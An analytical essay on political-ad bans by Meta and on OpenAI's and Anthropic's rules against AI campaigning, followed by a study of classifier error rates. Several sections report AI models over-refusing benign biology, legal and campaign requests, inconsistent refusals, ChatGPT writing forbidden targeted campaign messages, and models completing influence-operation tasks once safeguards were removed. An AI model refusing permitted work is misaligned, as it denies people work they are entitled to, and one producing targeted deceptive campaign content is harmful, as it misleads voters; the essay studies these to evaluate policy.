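French newsrooms lost their ads in the middle of their year-end campaigns under Meta's ban on political ads in Europe. Marie-Agnès Cuisset, digital marketing chief of the Catholic newspaper La Croix, said Meta blocked every campaign the paper ran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025). Meta's software looked for trigger words, and the company advised rewriting headlines such as "What's the future of public healthcare?" Meta also rejected ads for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame, and those rejections are hard to justify even under its own definition of political ads.

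Julie Lelièvre, who runs marketing at the environmental news outlet Vert, complained that the policy did not suit newsrooms. "You can cover an issue without endorsing it," she said. Twitter had made an exception in 2019 for news publishers promoting their reporting, but Meta did not. Documentary film-makers have had similar trouble with the social-issue category. Documentary magazine reports that Meta rejected an ad for Connie Field's film *Democracy Noir* in December 2025, and that Field was surprised Meta treated the word "democracy" as objectionable.

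Many French outlets had spent months getting certified by Meta to run political and social-issue ads, assuming this would keep them within EU law. When the ban began, Meta automatically filtered out certified accounts. La Croix gave up its certification and its ads came back. The newspaper also recovered some blocked posts by appealing, so giving up certification may not explain everything it got back.

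A ban of this kind is most likely to block advertisers who declared themselves, because the platform already has their names and has to search for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 harmless advertisers and 100 deceptive ones run ads on social issues, and 600 of the harmless advertisers and 10 of the deceptive ones are certified. If the platform blocks every certified account and catches a tenth of the others, it shuts out 640 of the harmless advertisers (64%) and 19 of the deceptive ones (19%).

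In general, if a share *c* of a group is certified and the platform catches a share *t* of the rest, it blocks *c* + (1 − *c*)*t* of the group. When *t* is small, the blocked share is close to *c*. In the example, an advertiser that drops its certification cuts its risk of being blocked from 100% to 10%, so even honest advertisers have a reason to leave the register. If they leave, the platform loses the list that made its ban easy to enforce.

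The French case is hard to reconcile with the Hungarian one, where candidates who had verified their identities with Meta could still advertise. Those candidates may also have dropped their certification, or Meta may have applied the filter unevenly. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

Account-wide penalties add to the burden on honest advertisers. Marie-Laure Gardaz, marketing director of the small quarterly magazine XXI, told CJR that one flagged ad "paralyzes the entire account". The anonymous operators of Hungary's Kutyakalandok page kept running ads despite repeated removals, and losing the page would have done them little harm. XXI can't easily start again under another name because it has a reputation and an audience to protect.

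Some outlets are looking for ways to reach readers without buying ads. Vert's collaboration with Le Tréma, a creator known for memes, drew nearly four million views, and Lelièvre thought paying a creator might be a better use of money than paying Meta.

### Who gains when the ads stop?

Critics argue that the bans favour politicians who already do well in social media feeds. Without ads, a candidate depends on the platform's ranking system to reach voters, and such systems tend to promote posts that provoke strong reactions. Eighteen organisations, including Liberties and Who Targets Me, warned in the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meta’s Decision to Stop Serving Political Ads* (2025) that this could disadvantage moderate and non-partisan groups.

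Advertising bans also make it harder for local candidates to reach their own voters. A few hundred euros used to buy ads aimed at the voters in one district, according to Who Targets Me. An ordinary post can't be aimed that way, and may reach people elsewhere in the country who can't vote for the candidate.

Spending figures show which parties lost the most advertising. *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, compares party spending on Meta in ten EU countries since January 2022. Centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of the spending in eight countries, and for 70% or more in Germany and Denmark. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in three months. The far-right AfD spent roughly €385,000 of this (2.75%), and the Greens spent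 about ten times as much as the AfD, according to Who Targets Me.

Who Targets Me concluded that the loss of these ads probably helped the AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt election in September 2026. The spending figures are weak evidence for that, because they show that other parties lost more ads but not that they lost votes as a result. The AfD had already won about a fifth of the national vote in February 2025, when its rivals could still outspend it online.

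AlgoSoc also cites research that found relatively small effects from political advertising. Parties that spend more tend to get more votes, but large parties have more money to begin with. If ads have little effect, losing them can't have hurt the centrist parties much. The Dutch election of October 2025, held a few weeks after Meta's ban began, also gives critics little support. The centrist party D66 spent the most in the campaign, using other channels, and looked like the winner when AlgoSoc published its analysis.

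AlgoSoc has better evidence about attention. While it was studying the Dutch elections, a far-right meme page drew more total engagement than any other political page on Facebook. The page posted AI-generated racist images and attacks on politicians. Journalists found that two members of parliament were running it, and the pair deleted it after the scandal. An ad ban would not have affected them, because they reached their audience without ads, but it would have stopped a rival from paying for a reply.

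Hungary is the strongest counterexample to the critics' argument, because the party in power lost the most advertising under the ban. According to Krekó and Molnár, government-affiliated advertisers, including government agencies, friendly media and Fidesz politicians, accounted for 87% of Hungary's political ad spending on Google and Meta before the ban. Hungary's total spending was eight times the Czech Republic's, even though the Czechs had an election that year. Some people in Hungary's opposition told Who Targets Me that a ban would help them by removing one of Orbán's advantages.

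Who Targets Me replied that algorithms and paid influencers would promote Orbán's message anyway. Both sides were partly right, since Fidesz evaded the ban but visible spending by Fidesz and its allies still fell steeply. After the ban, pro-government groups also ran more than 4,000 ads to draw people into new online networks, where Fidesz could reach them without paying for each message.

How a ban affects fairness therefore depends on who was buying the ads. In Germany the buyers were mostly mainstream parties competing with one another, and a ban did little to correct an imbalance between them. In Hungary one side bought nearly all the ads, partly through government agencies. A spending cap, or a rule against campaign ads by public bodies, would address that more directly and leave charities alone. But Hungary's many proxy groups would make either rule hard to enforce, which is the best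 argument for a blunt measure like a ban.

### Canada's news block

In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada in response to the Online News Act, which was meant to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Unlike the EU ban, the block applied to ordinary posts as well as ads. It also covered news publishers, who are much easier to identify than advertisers who address social issues.

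*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (Pehlivan, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares Facebook posts collected before and after the block. Engagement fell by about 64% on the pages of national news outlets and 85% on those of local ones. Nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months. Some might have stopped anyway, but the timing makes the block the most likely cause for most of them.

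Meta meant to block local newspapers, so a clear category did not protect them. Better identification reduces mistakes about who belongs in a category, but it also makes a ban more effective against everyone who belongs.

The block did less to stop the news itself from circulating. Many users posted screenshots of Canadian articles in political groups on Facebook. They posted fewer screenshots than they had links before the block, but each drew similar engagement, and activity in the groups stayed largely stable. Pehlivan and colleagues also found fewer links to misinformation in these groups, but could not say whether this was because users or Meta's algorithms had changed. Facebook users could still read and argue about the news, but the screenshots didn't link to the websites of the newspapers that had paid for the reporting.

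## Did AI companies' bans on political campaigning work?

Nobody outside an AI company can count the campaign emails its chatbot has written, because the conversations are private. Evidence on the AI companies' bans therefore comes from the wording of the rules, a few tests by journalists and researchers, and what the companies publish about themselves. Political ads are easier to check, since Meta's and Google's ad libraries let outsiders count at least some of the ads that broke those companies' rules.

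### A rule that few companies had

Bans on campaigning were never the industry norm. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, and listed every kind of use they prohibited. In April 2024 the list had 127 entries. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of them, OpenAI's covered 46, and the policy of Writer, a smaller American company, covered 14.

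Twenty-six of the policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only nine mentioned political content. So developers that worried about elections in 2024 usually had a content-based rule against falsehoods and no ban on politics. Nine is only a rough estimate of the number of campaigning bans, because Klyman counted a restriction only when its wording nearly matched a category on his list.

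Twelve of the 30 developers had released the weights of their main models, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Some of these developers write their restrictions into the licence, as Meta did for Llama 2, and more than 3,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face used that licence. But a developer can't see what people do with a copy that runs elsewhere, so a campaigning ban in the licence works only on people who read it and choose to obey, or who fear a lawsuit.

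Developers that kept their models on their own servers could see far more of how people used them, but told the public little about it. Klyman found that developers alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose these policies to regulators, but doesn't require developers to enforce them. China's July 2023 rules went further and required providers to act against illegal use, for instance by warning users or cutting them off.

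Disclosure improved for a while and then got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average had risen from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because several companies explained how they enforced their usage policies. In 2025 it fell to 40.69. Some of the fall may have come from the researchers changing many of the questions and adding companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies already in the index also lost points, including OpenAI, which dropped 14, and Anthropic, which dropped five.

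The companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release, which is the information an outsider would need to judge whether a ban on campaigning worked.

### OpenAI's rule, from 2023 to 2026

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, OpenAI's policy in 2023 banned political advocacy and lobbying outright. It also prohibited generating campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at specific demographics and building campaign chatbots, so its rules covered scale and targeting from early on.

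The dispute with FiscalNote that year shows where OpenAI drew the line in practice. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* attributes the dispute to how FiscalNote had described its products. One of them, VoterVoice, helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to another, SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, including the subject lines. A strict ban on political advocacy would have covered both products.

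In January 2024 OpenAI announced that it would not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying "until we know more", according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Is Banning Politicians From Using ChatGPT in Campaigns*. It was still studying how well its tools worked for personalised persuasion. The same month it cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot for a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running for president. The chatbot, Dean.Bot, imitated Phillips.

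The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* treats the case as one of misinformation, but a ban on campaigning would have applied even if everything Dean.Bot told voters was true. The case was also very easy to enforce, since the bot was public and carried the candidate's first name. Even so, OpenAI could only withdraw its own model, and the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source one.

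By June 2026 OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of its rule against scaled campaign messaging. The rule covers text, sound and images, and both direct and implied advocacy. A campaign may still use ChatGPT for help with speeches, internal memos, coding, security, budgets and research, including poll summaries. It may also ask for slogans, as long as a person will deliver them.

OpenAI's policy is now partly a rule about conduct, because the subject of a request no longer determines whether it is allowed. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. Nobody may use its services to decide which voter or donor should receive which message, to run a chatbot that talks to the public for a campaign, or to connect campaign messages to another company's distribution tool, even if the messages are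 truthful. Other parts of the policy restrict content, such as the ban on fake endorsements and fake letters from voters. Lobbying is still banned as a category.

The page gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled" and uses format to draw the line instead. Its prohibited examples include emails, texts, robocalls and push notifications, and its permitted examples include speeches and talking points. This rule is easier to enforce than a limit on audience size, because a model can usually recognize a request for an email. But like the restaurant owner's ban on dogs, it fits its purpose loosely. It appears to forbid a candidate's fundraising email to thirty old friends, yet it permits a speech that a million people watch on television.

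Under the 2026 text, SmartCheck might have broken the rules too, at least if its customers had been promoting a candidate, because it adapted emails meant for mass distribution. OpenAI has spelled out more of what campaigns may do, but some of its current prohibitions seem to cover uses it tolerated in 2023.

The company's reasons for the ban have barely changed. In 2024 it wanted to learn more about persuasion, and in 2026 it wanted to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Both reasons imply a temporary ban, but the company gave no test for when it should end.

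### Three small tests of ChatGPT

In August 2023 the Washington Post asked ChatGPT to "write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and to make a case that would persuade a city-dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden. ChatGPT answered both requests immediately. The message for suburban women promised economic growth, job creation and a safe environment for their families.

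A few months earlier, OpenAI had told Semafor that it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text. Even if it worked perfectly, that classifier could have missed both of the Post's prompts, because each asked for only one message and broke the rule through its choice of audience.

The Mozilla Foundation tried something similar in 2024 with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited campaign material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Mozilla concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce the policy. That fits Mozilla's test but is too strong as a general conclusion, because OpenAI had just enforced the same policy against Delphi, a company with a public product. ChatGPT still wrote campaign ads for individual subscribers.

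ChatGPT looked stricter by the end of the Post's 2026 test, when it refused to write the veteran's texts to mothers that it had written weeks earlier. A change in the rule's wording probably doesn't explain this, because the definition on OpenAI's page was the same on 5 September as in June, though the company had edited the page about a week earlier. More likely, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT applied the rule, or the replies simply varied, as they did when ChatGPT answered one request for a donation email and refused an identical one on the same day.

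A refusal that users can get past by asking again delays a determined campaign by a few minutes but keeps a more law-abiding one from using the tool. The Post's prompts were also easy to catch, because they named presidential candidates or mentioned a run for office.

All three tests were small. They prove that ChatGPT could write forbidden material on the days it was tested, but not how often it did, which would take many attempts to measure. Even if a tester sent the same prompt 20 times and ChatGPT refused ten, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 73%. The tests also covered only one company's chatbot, so they provide no evidence about the other developers whose policies mentioned political content.

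### What 39 subscriptions can show

The Post's other evidence, from campaign finance records, has different weaknesses. It found 39 congressional candidates who had paid OpenAI, but the payments alone didn't break the company's rules, which allow campaigns to use ChatGPT for many kinds of office work. Only two candidates declared a use that OpenAI appears to forbid, which was advertising. They may have meant something permitted, such as brainstorming slogans for a candidate to deliver. If they meant making ads, they either didn't know the rule or didn't expect OpenAI to enforce it.

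The figure of 39 is also likely too low a count of candidates whose campaigns used ChatGPT. A campaign has no ChatGPT payment to report if a staffer uses a free account, or if a consultant holds the subscription and charges for the finished work.

OpenAI could read the same filings and list the campaigns that pay for its products. Being on the list would not prove that a campaign broke the rule, but reviewers could use it to decide which accounts to look at first. This would be similar to matching advertisers against a register of candidates, which Facebook failed to do in Brazil. The main drawback is that it would unfairly bring extra scrutiny to campaigns that reported their spending openly and none to those that used a private account.

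Political consultants object to where OpenAI draws the line. Eric Wilson complains that ChatGPT is allowed to help with a policy but not with a post promoting it. His complaint is partly fair, because OpenAI's stated wish to give society time to adapt doesn't explain why the post is more dangerous than the policy. A better defence is that a campaign needs only one policy on early-childhood education, but with a chatbot it could send out ten thousand versions of the post, each written for a different kind of parent. That justifies limits on volume and targeting, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a single post that goes to everyone.

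The consultants also predicted that campaigns would hand more of this work to super PACs. OpenAI's rule applies to those groups too, but the shift would make it harder to enforce. The payment would appear in the super PAC's accounts or be folded into a consultant's invoice, so a reporter who searched only the candidates' own filings would miss it.

### OpenAI's war room

In late October 2026 OpenAI set up an Election Operations Center to run until all the midterm votes had been counted. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, wrote that its purpose was to keep the company's models from going rogue and to stop people from using them in breach of its terms. Josh Lawson, who leads OpenAI's work on civic and strategic risk, said the center would bring the company's teams together to respond quickly and enforce its policies, according to WPXI's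 *Election 2026* (2026). The center was also meant to help people find out when, where and how to vote.

The best-documented results of OpenAI's monitoring that year concern foreign influence operations. In October it reported that Russian and Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians had used it to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates exposed influence campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A filter on campaign messages probably wouldn't have stopped the updates. Investigators who could read a whole account learned more from them than they would have from the propaganda.

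The success was real, but its benefit to voters was limited. OpenAI said the fake Israeli institute it exposed in August had apparently reached only small audiences. More importantly, these operators were lying about who they were, so a rule against deception would have justified closing their accounts even if OpenAI had let all honest American campaigns use ChatGPT freely.

Content-based rules also had failures in the same season. Election security researchers asked several chatbots for misleading pictures and got realistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and another holding a foreign passport. Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic called the results "ominous" in a passage that appears in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Most developers had prohibited disinformation long before 2026, so a rule against certain content does not guarantee that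 a model will recognise it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its ban

Anthropic's ban was wider than OpenAI's. Its June 2024 policy prohibited using Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also prohibited lobbying, including advocacy meant to sway public opinion on specific legislation. Both rules applied regardless of how much content a user produced. Read literally, the first covered a student's persuasive essay on nuclear power, and the second covered a resident's letter to the newspaper about a housing bill.

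The same section of Anthropic's policy contained rules unrelated to taking sides, which prohibited false information about how to take part in an election, attempts to discourage voting, and attacks on voting machines. The company could therefore remove the ban on advocacy and keep these rules.

Anthropic replaced its ban on political campaigning in August 2025, with effect from 15 September. It said the ban had seemed appropriate while the effect of AI-generated content on democracy was unknown, but users had complained that it got in the way of legitimate work. The new rules prohibit uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting".

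Anthropic's explanation gives good reason to think the old rule was too broad, but little reason to think the danger had passed. The company wrote that it still took the risks seriously, and it cited no finding that they had turned out smaller than it had feared. The decision makes more sense as a judgment about how well the rule fit the risks. If Anthropic feared deception and disruption, it could prohibit those and allow honest advocacy. The new rules would do much less to address the risk if it had feared that large amounts of honest but machine-written persuasion would harm elections.

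The clause on targeting retains part of that second concern. A campaign that uses personal data to choose which voters see which message may be telling each of them the truth, but Anthropic objects because it considers this invasive as well as potentially misleading. OpenAI forbids much the same conduct. The two companies still differ most on honest messages that a campaign wants to send to many people.

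Neither company's text settles every case, but the table gives a plausible reading of how they treat four requests.

| Request | OpenAI's 2026 rule | Anthropic's rules since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| An honest fundraising text for a list of supporters | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| A plan for which voters should get which message | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
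| A fake endorsement | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The veteran's text to mothers is harder to classify than the plain fundraising text in the second row. A message written for mothers has a target audience, but writing it requires no data about any particular mother. Whether that counts as voter targeting depends on how Anthropic's reviewers interpret the phrase.

### Anthropic's tests, and why they don't settle the comparison

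Anthropic has been preparing its models for elections since July 2023, and testing them was one of three parts of that work, according to its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024). The most useful published figures come from its April 2026 test with 600 single requests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%.

A model that refused all 300 harmful prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, even if the prompts were a random sample of users' harmful requests about elections. They probably were not a random sample. Anthropic based them on how people talk to Claude about elections, but people who plan to deceive voters have a reason to phrase their requests in ways that no tester has thought of.

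The scores were lower when Anthropic simulated influence operations, in which a user worked towards the goal over several turns. A request that looks harmless on its own can be one step in building a fake news site. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time, although Sonnet had almost never failed on single prompts.

Anthropic then tested whether a model could plan and run such an operation by itself. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though they still needed substantial human direction. Because models can now do much of this work, the quality of their refusals matters more than it did in 2023, when people worried mostly about text that a person would have to send.

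Comparing Anthropic's 99.8% with the Post's experience with ChatGPT doesn't show that content-based rules work better than bans, mainly because the two companies had different goals. When ChatGPT wrote the veteran's fundraising texts in July, it apparently broke OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's test counted creating campaign content among the legitimate requests, so the same reply would probably have been a success there, and ChatGPT's refusal in September would have been an error.

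The testers also had different aims and different access. Anthropic wrote its own prompts and marked the answers itself, and it had an interest in a good result. The Post was looking for failures, which made a better story than successes. Anthropic tested how its models respond, and says it adds further monitoring when it deploys them. The Post used ChatGPT as any customer would, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place that day. A score from a test like Anthropic's could be lower or higher than what a user of the finished product would see.

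Half of Anthropic's prompts were legitimate, so a model that refuses too much scores lower. The Post's test had no comparable set of legitimate prompts, so ChatGPT would have passed it by refusing every request that mentioned politics, including a voter's question about where to register. Refusing such questions would have been a serious failure, because around one in five American voters had used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote, or said they might, according to a Rainey Center poll cited in Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*.

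To compare OpenAI and Anthropic fairly, researchers would send the same few hundred requests to both companies' chatbots, repeat each one many times, and have outsiders judge every reply against both companies' rules. This would separate two questions that existing tests combine: how well each company enforces its own rule, and how much harmless campaigning each rule prevents. The second question doesn't really need an experiment, because Anthropic's rules have since September 2025 allowed a good deal of honest campaign writing that OpenAI's rule forbids.

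### $137 million of ads

By mid-October 2026, American political campaigns and groups had spent $137 million promoting ads made with AI. More than 80% of the ads came from Republican campaigns or groups aligned with them, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). A later count put spending for the November elections at $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The ads themselves may have cost very little to make.

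These figures show that AI-made campaign material became common while one of the largest AI companies had a ban on producing it. They don't identify the tools used to make the ads, so it is unclear how many, if any, broke OpenAI's or Anthropic's rule. OpenAI also refuses to run political ads on its own platform, but campaigns could buy space in plenty of other places.

Some of the ads used AI to show an opponent next to a polarising Democrat such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. OpenAI's rule covers images and video that attack a candidate. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to create fake digital content to influence political discourse, so a scene that never happened would be hard to justify under its rules too. The ban and the content-based rules would probably have led to the same refusal. Campaigns could make these ads anyway because neither company's rule applies to anyone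 else's model and because, as Dale Leal (2026) pointed out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, the United States had no federal regulation of AI in politics.

Text messages show the same gap. OPB reported that companies now offer campaigns texting bots that sound like the candidate, hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once and learn what each voter wants. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns were using AI texting mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. OpenAI forbids using its services for automated texts that promote a candidate. A vendor that wants to sell such texts can switch to another supplier or run an open model itself, which is what Dean.Bot's backers reportedly had in mind in 2024.

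A ban by one company could still matter if its product were much better than the alternatives, or if switching were expensive. Neither seems likely for fundraising texts, which many models can write well enough. A ban may matter more to a small campaign with a ChatGPT subscription and no technical staff than to a national committee with several vendors. In that case, it would mostly restrain the campaigns least able to send messages in bulk.

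If every developer had adopted and enforced OpenAI's rule in 2026, it would also have restricted Republican advertising more than Democratic advertising. Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events and to track opinion on social media, and one expected AI agents to telephone voters, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Democratic operatives were slower to adopt AI, partly because they worried about privacy and their own jobs, and with few exceptions the party was not using it in ads. The Republicans' simulations and opinion tracking look more like the research and trend analysis that OpenAI allows.

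In 2023, Meta tried to address the limits of a single company's ban with two rules. It barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools, along with advertisers in fields such as health, housing and financial services, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. It also required political advertisers worldwide to disclose their use of generative AI, including other companies' tools. The first rule was easy to enforce, because Meta could leave the tools out of an advertiser's account, but it didn't affect ads made elsewhere. The second covered those ads but relied on advertisers to report their own AI use. More than 70% of the 220 AI-made political videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had found across the 2026 midterm campaign by 11 October carried no disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

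## How accurately can AI requests and outputs be judged one by one?

The worked example assumed a filter that catches 80% of deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones, and such a filter did better than a ban on campaigns. Published results give some idea of how real filters perform. Most concern chemistry, biology and hacking, where AI companies fear the worst misuse, but companies enforce their election rules with much the same tools.

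### From a written rule to a refusal

A usage policy is too general for software to apply directly. For example, a ban on helping with biological weapons doesn't settle whether a question about growing a virus is allowed. Anthropic therefore wrote a more detailed document, called a constitution, that describes what its biology classifier should allow and what it should block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples of why that line is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

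Developers also train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests. The model learns from examples and can pick up the wrong lesson, such as refusing any prompt with the word "kill", even if the user wants to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two test sets for it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and its creators found that fixation on individual words was a primary cause of false refusals. OR-Bench has 80,000 benign prompts that look toxic, divided into ten categories.

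The same paper used criminal-law settings to test small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The models refused more often when the prompt invoked a legal authority. A separate cybersecurity study had found that users who stated their authorisation also got more refusals. Larger models may behave differently, but these results are a problem for any content-based rule that relies on honest users to explain themselves.

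Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, very rarely over-refused prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The models' replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai than when testers used it directly, without a system prompt, so the same model can have different error rates in different products.

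### Reading the question with the answer

A trained model sometimes complies when it should refuse, so companies add classifiers. Anthropic previously used one classifier for requests and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three newer ones that examine the request and the output together. A classifier that reads only one of them can lack the information it needs. For example, whether the answer "about twice as much" is harmful depends on the question.

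The version built for production works in two stages. The first uses little compute to check the model's internal activity in every exchange. The second uses a group of classifiers, which need more compute, to examine the exchanges that the first stage flags. The researchers measured how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand queries and how often the system refused real users in its first week.

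The error rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier set of classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions written by experts. A chemist asking expert-level questions would therefore have been blocked far more often than a student asking basic ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to defeat, so the researchers attribute the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

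Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique when it tested the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody had yet reported.

### Where to set the threshold

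A company may consider one missed harmful request as bad as *w* wrongly blocked honest ones, as in the worked example. If its classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the company does the least harm by blocking any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + *w*). For an exaggerated fundraising appeal, with *w* at five, the threshold is one in six. For help with a biological weapon, *w* might be 999, and the company would block any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

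Anthropic made wrongful blocks less harmful to users of Fable 5. When a classifier fires, an older and less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. If a fallback is a fifth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, the threshold in the weapons example drops to about one in 5,000. The company can then be more cautious, but a larger number of honest users get the weaker model.

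Anthropic was very cautious when it launched Fable 5. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, it refused about 35% of the tasks and sometimes switched models partway through one. Yet Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback to another model in more than 95% of sessions. Most people don't ask about biology or hacking, so they would seldom see a fallback, but a microbiologist would rarely get an answer from Fable 5 in her own field.

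A biology classifier that flags nearly every biology question is in practice a use-domain ban. In August 2026, Anthropic moved its classifier back towards a content-based rule. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company revised the classifier's constitution to describe exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, so most of the earlier ones had been unnecessary by the new constitution's standard. The classifier still blocks dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, so many professional biologists gained less than students and patients did.

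Telling users about filters can also increase false positives. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Anthropic had hidden them because it could then target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic had to make them broader, which blocked some harmless uses, at least until it improved the classifiers.

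### What a refusal rate measures

Two models with almost the same refusal rate can differ greatly in judgement. *BioFirewall* (2026) had several models screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 benign ones, and counted how often each model refused.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Benign stand-ins refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
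| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44.5% |

Opus 4.8 refused more of the toxins and fewer of the benign sequences than Sonnet 5, so it was better at telling them apart. But the task was defensive, and a refusal didn't help someone who wanted to know which sequences were dangerous, even when the sequence was a toxin.

*RefusalBench* (2026) also argues that refusal rates rank models misleadingly. Its main test has 141 prompts about biological research. The researchers added 15 prompts with no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, which a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. They ran each of these five times on each of 19 models, 1,425 calls in all. Software searched the first 600 characters of each reply for strong refusal phrases, so it could miss a refusal that came after a polite opening.

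Testing a prompt repeatedly matters because a model can refuse it once and answer it the next time, as ChatGPT did with the Washington Post's donation email. If a model had a 95% chance of refusing on each attempt, independently of the others, there would be about a 23% chance that it answered at least once in five attempts. A model's replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true figure depends on the prompt. The average failure rate can also be the same for a model that always fails on one prompt in twenty and a model that occasionally fails on every prompt.

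### When violations are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. Each day the filter blocks 950 harmful requests and 99,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are correct is *tp*/(*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If one request in 100,000 is harmful, raising *t* from 95% to 100% would barely change that share. For half the blocks to be correct with *t* at 95%, *f* would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

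Few tests are large enough to confirm such a low rate. A filter that makes no mistakes on *n* harmless prompts could still plausibly have a false-positive rate of up to 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in 105,000 would require a flawless run on about 316,000 harmless prompts, nearly four times as many prompts as OR-Bench contains. Companies can learn more from live traffic, but someone then has to decide which blocked requests were harmless.

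### Reviewers and accounts

If reviewers spent five minutes on each blocked request in this example, the company would need more than 1,000 of them working eight-hour shifts every day. Companies therefore have to let software make most decisions, and readers can't always tell from published error rates how much work is left for people.

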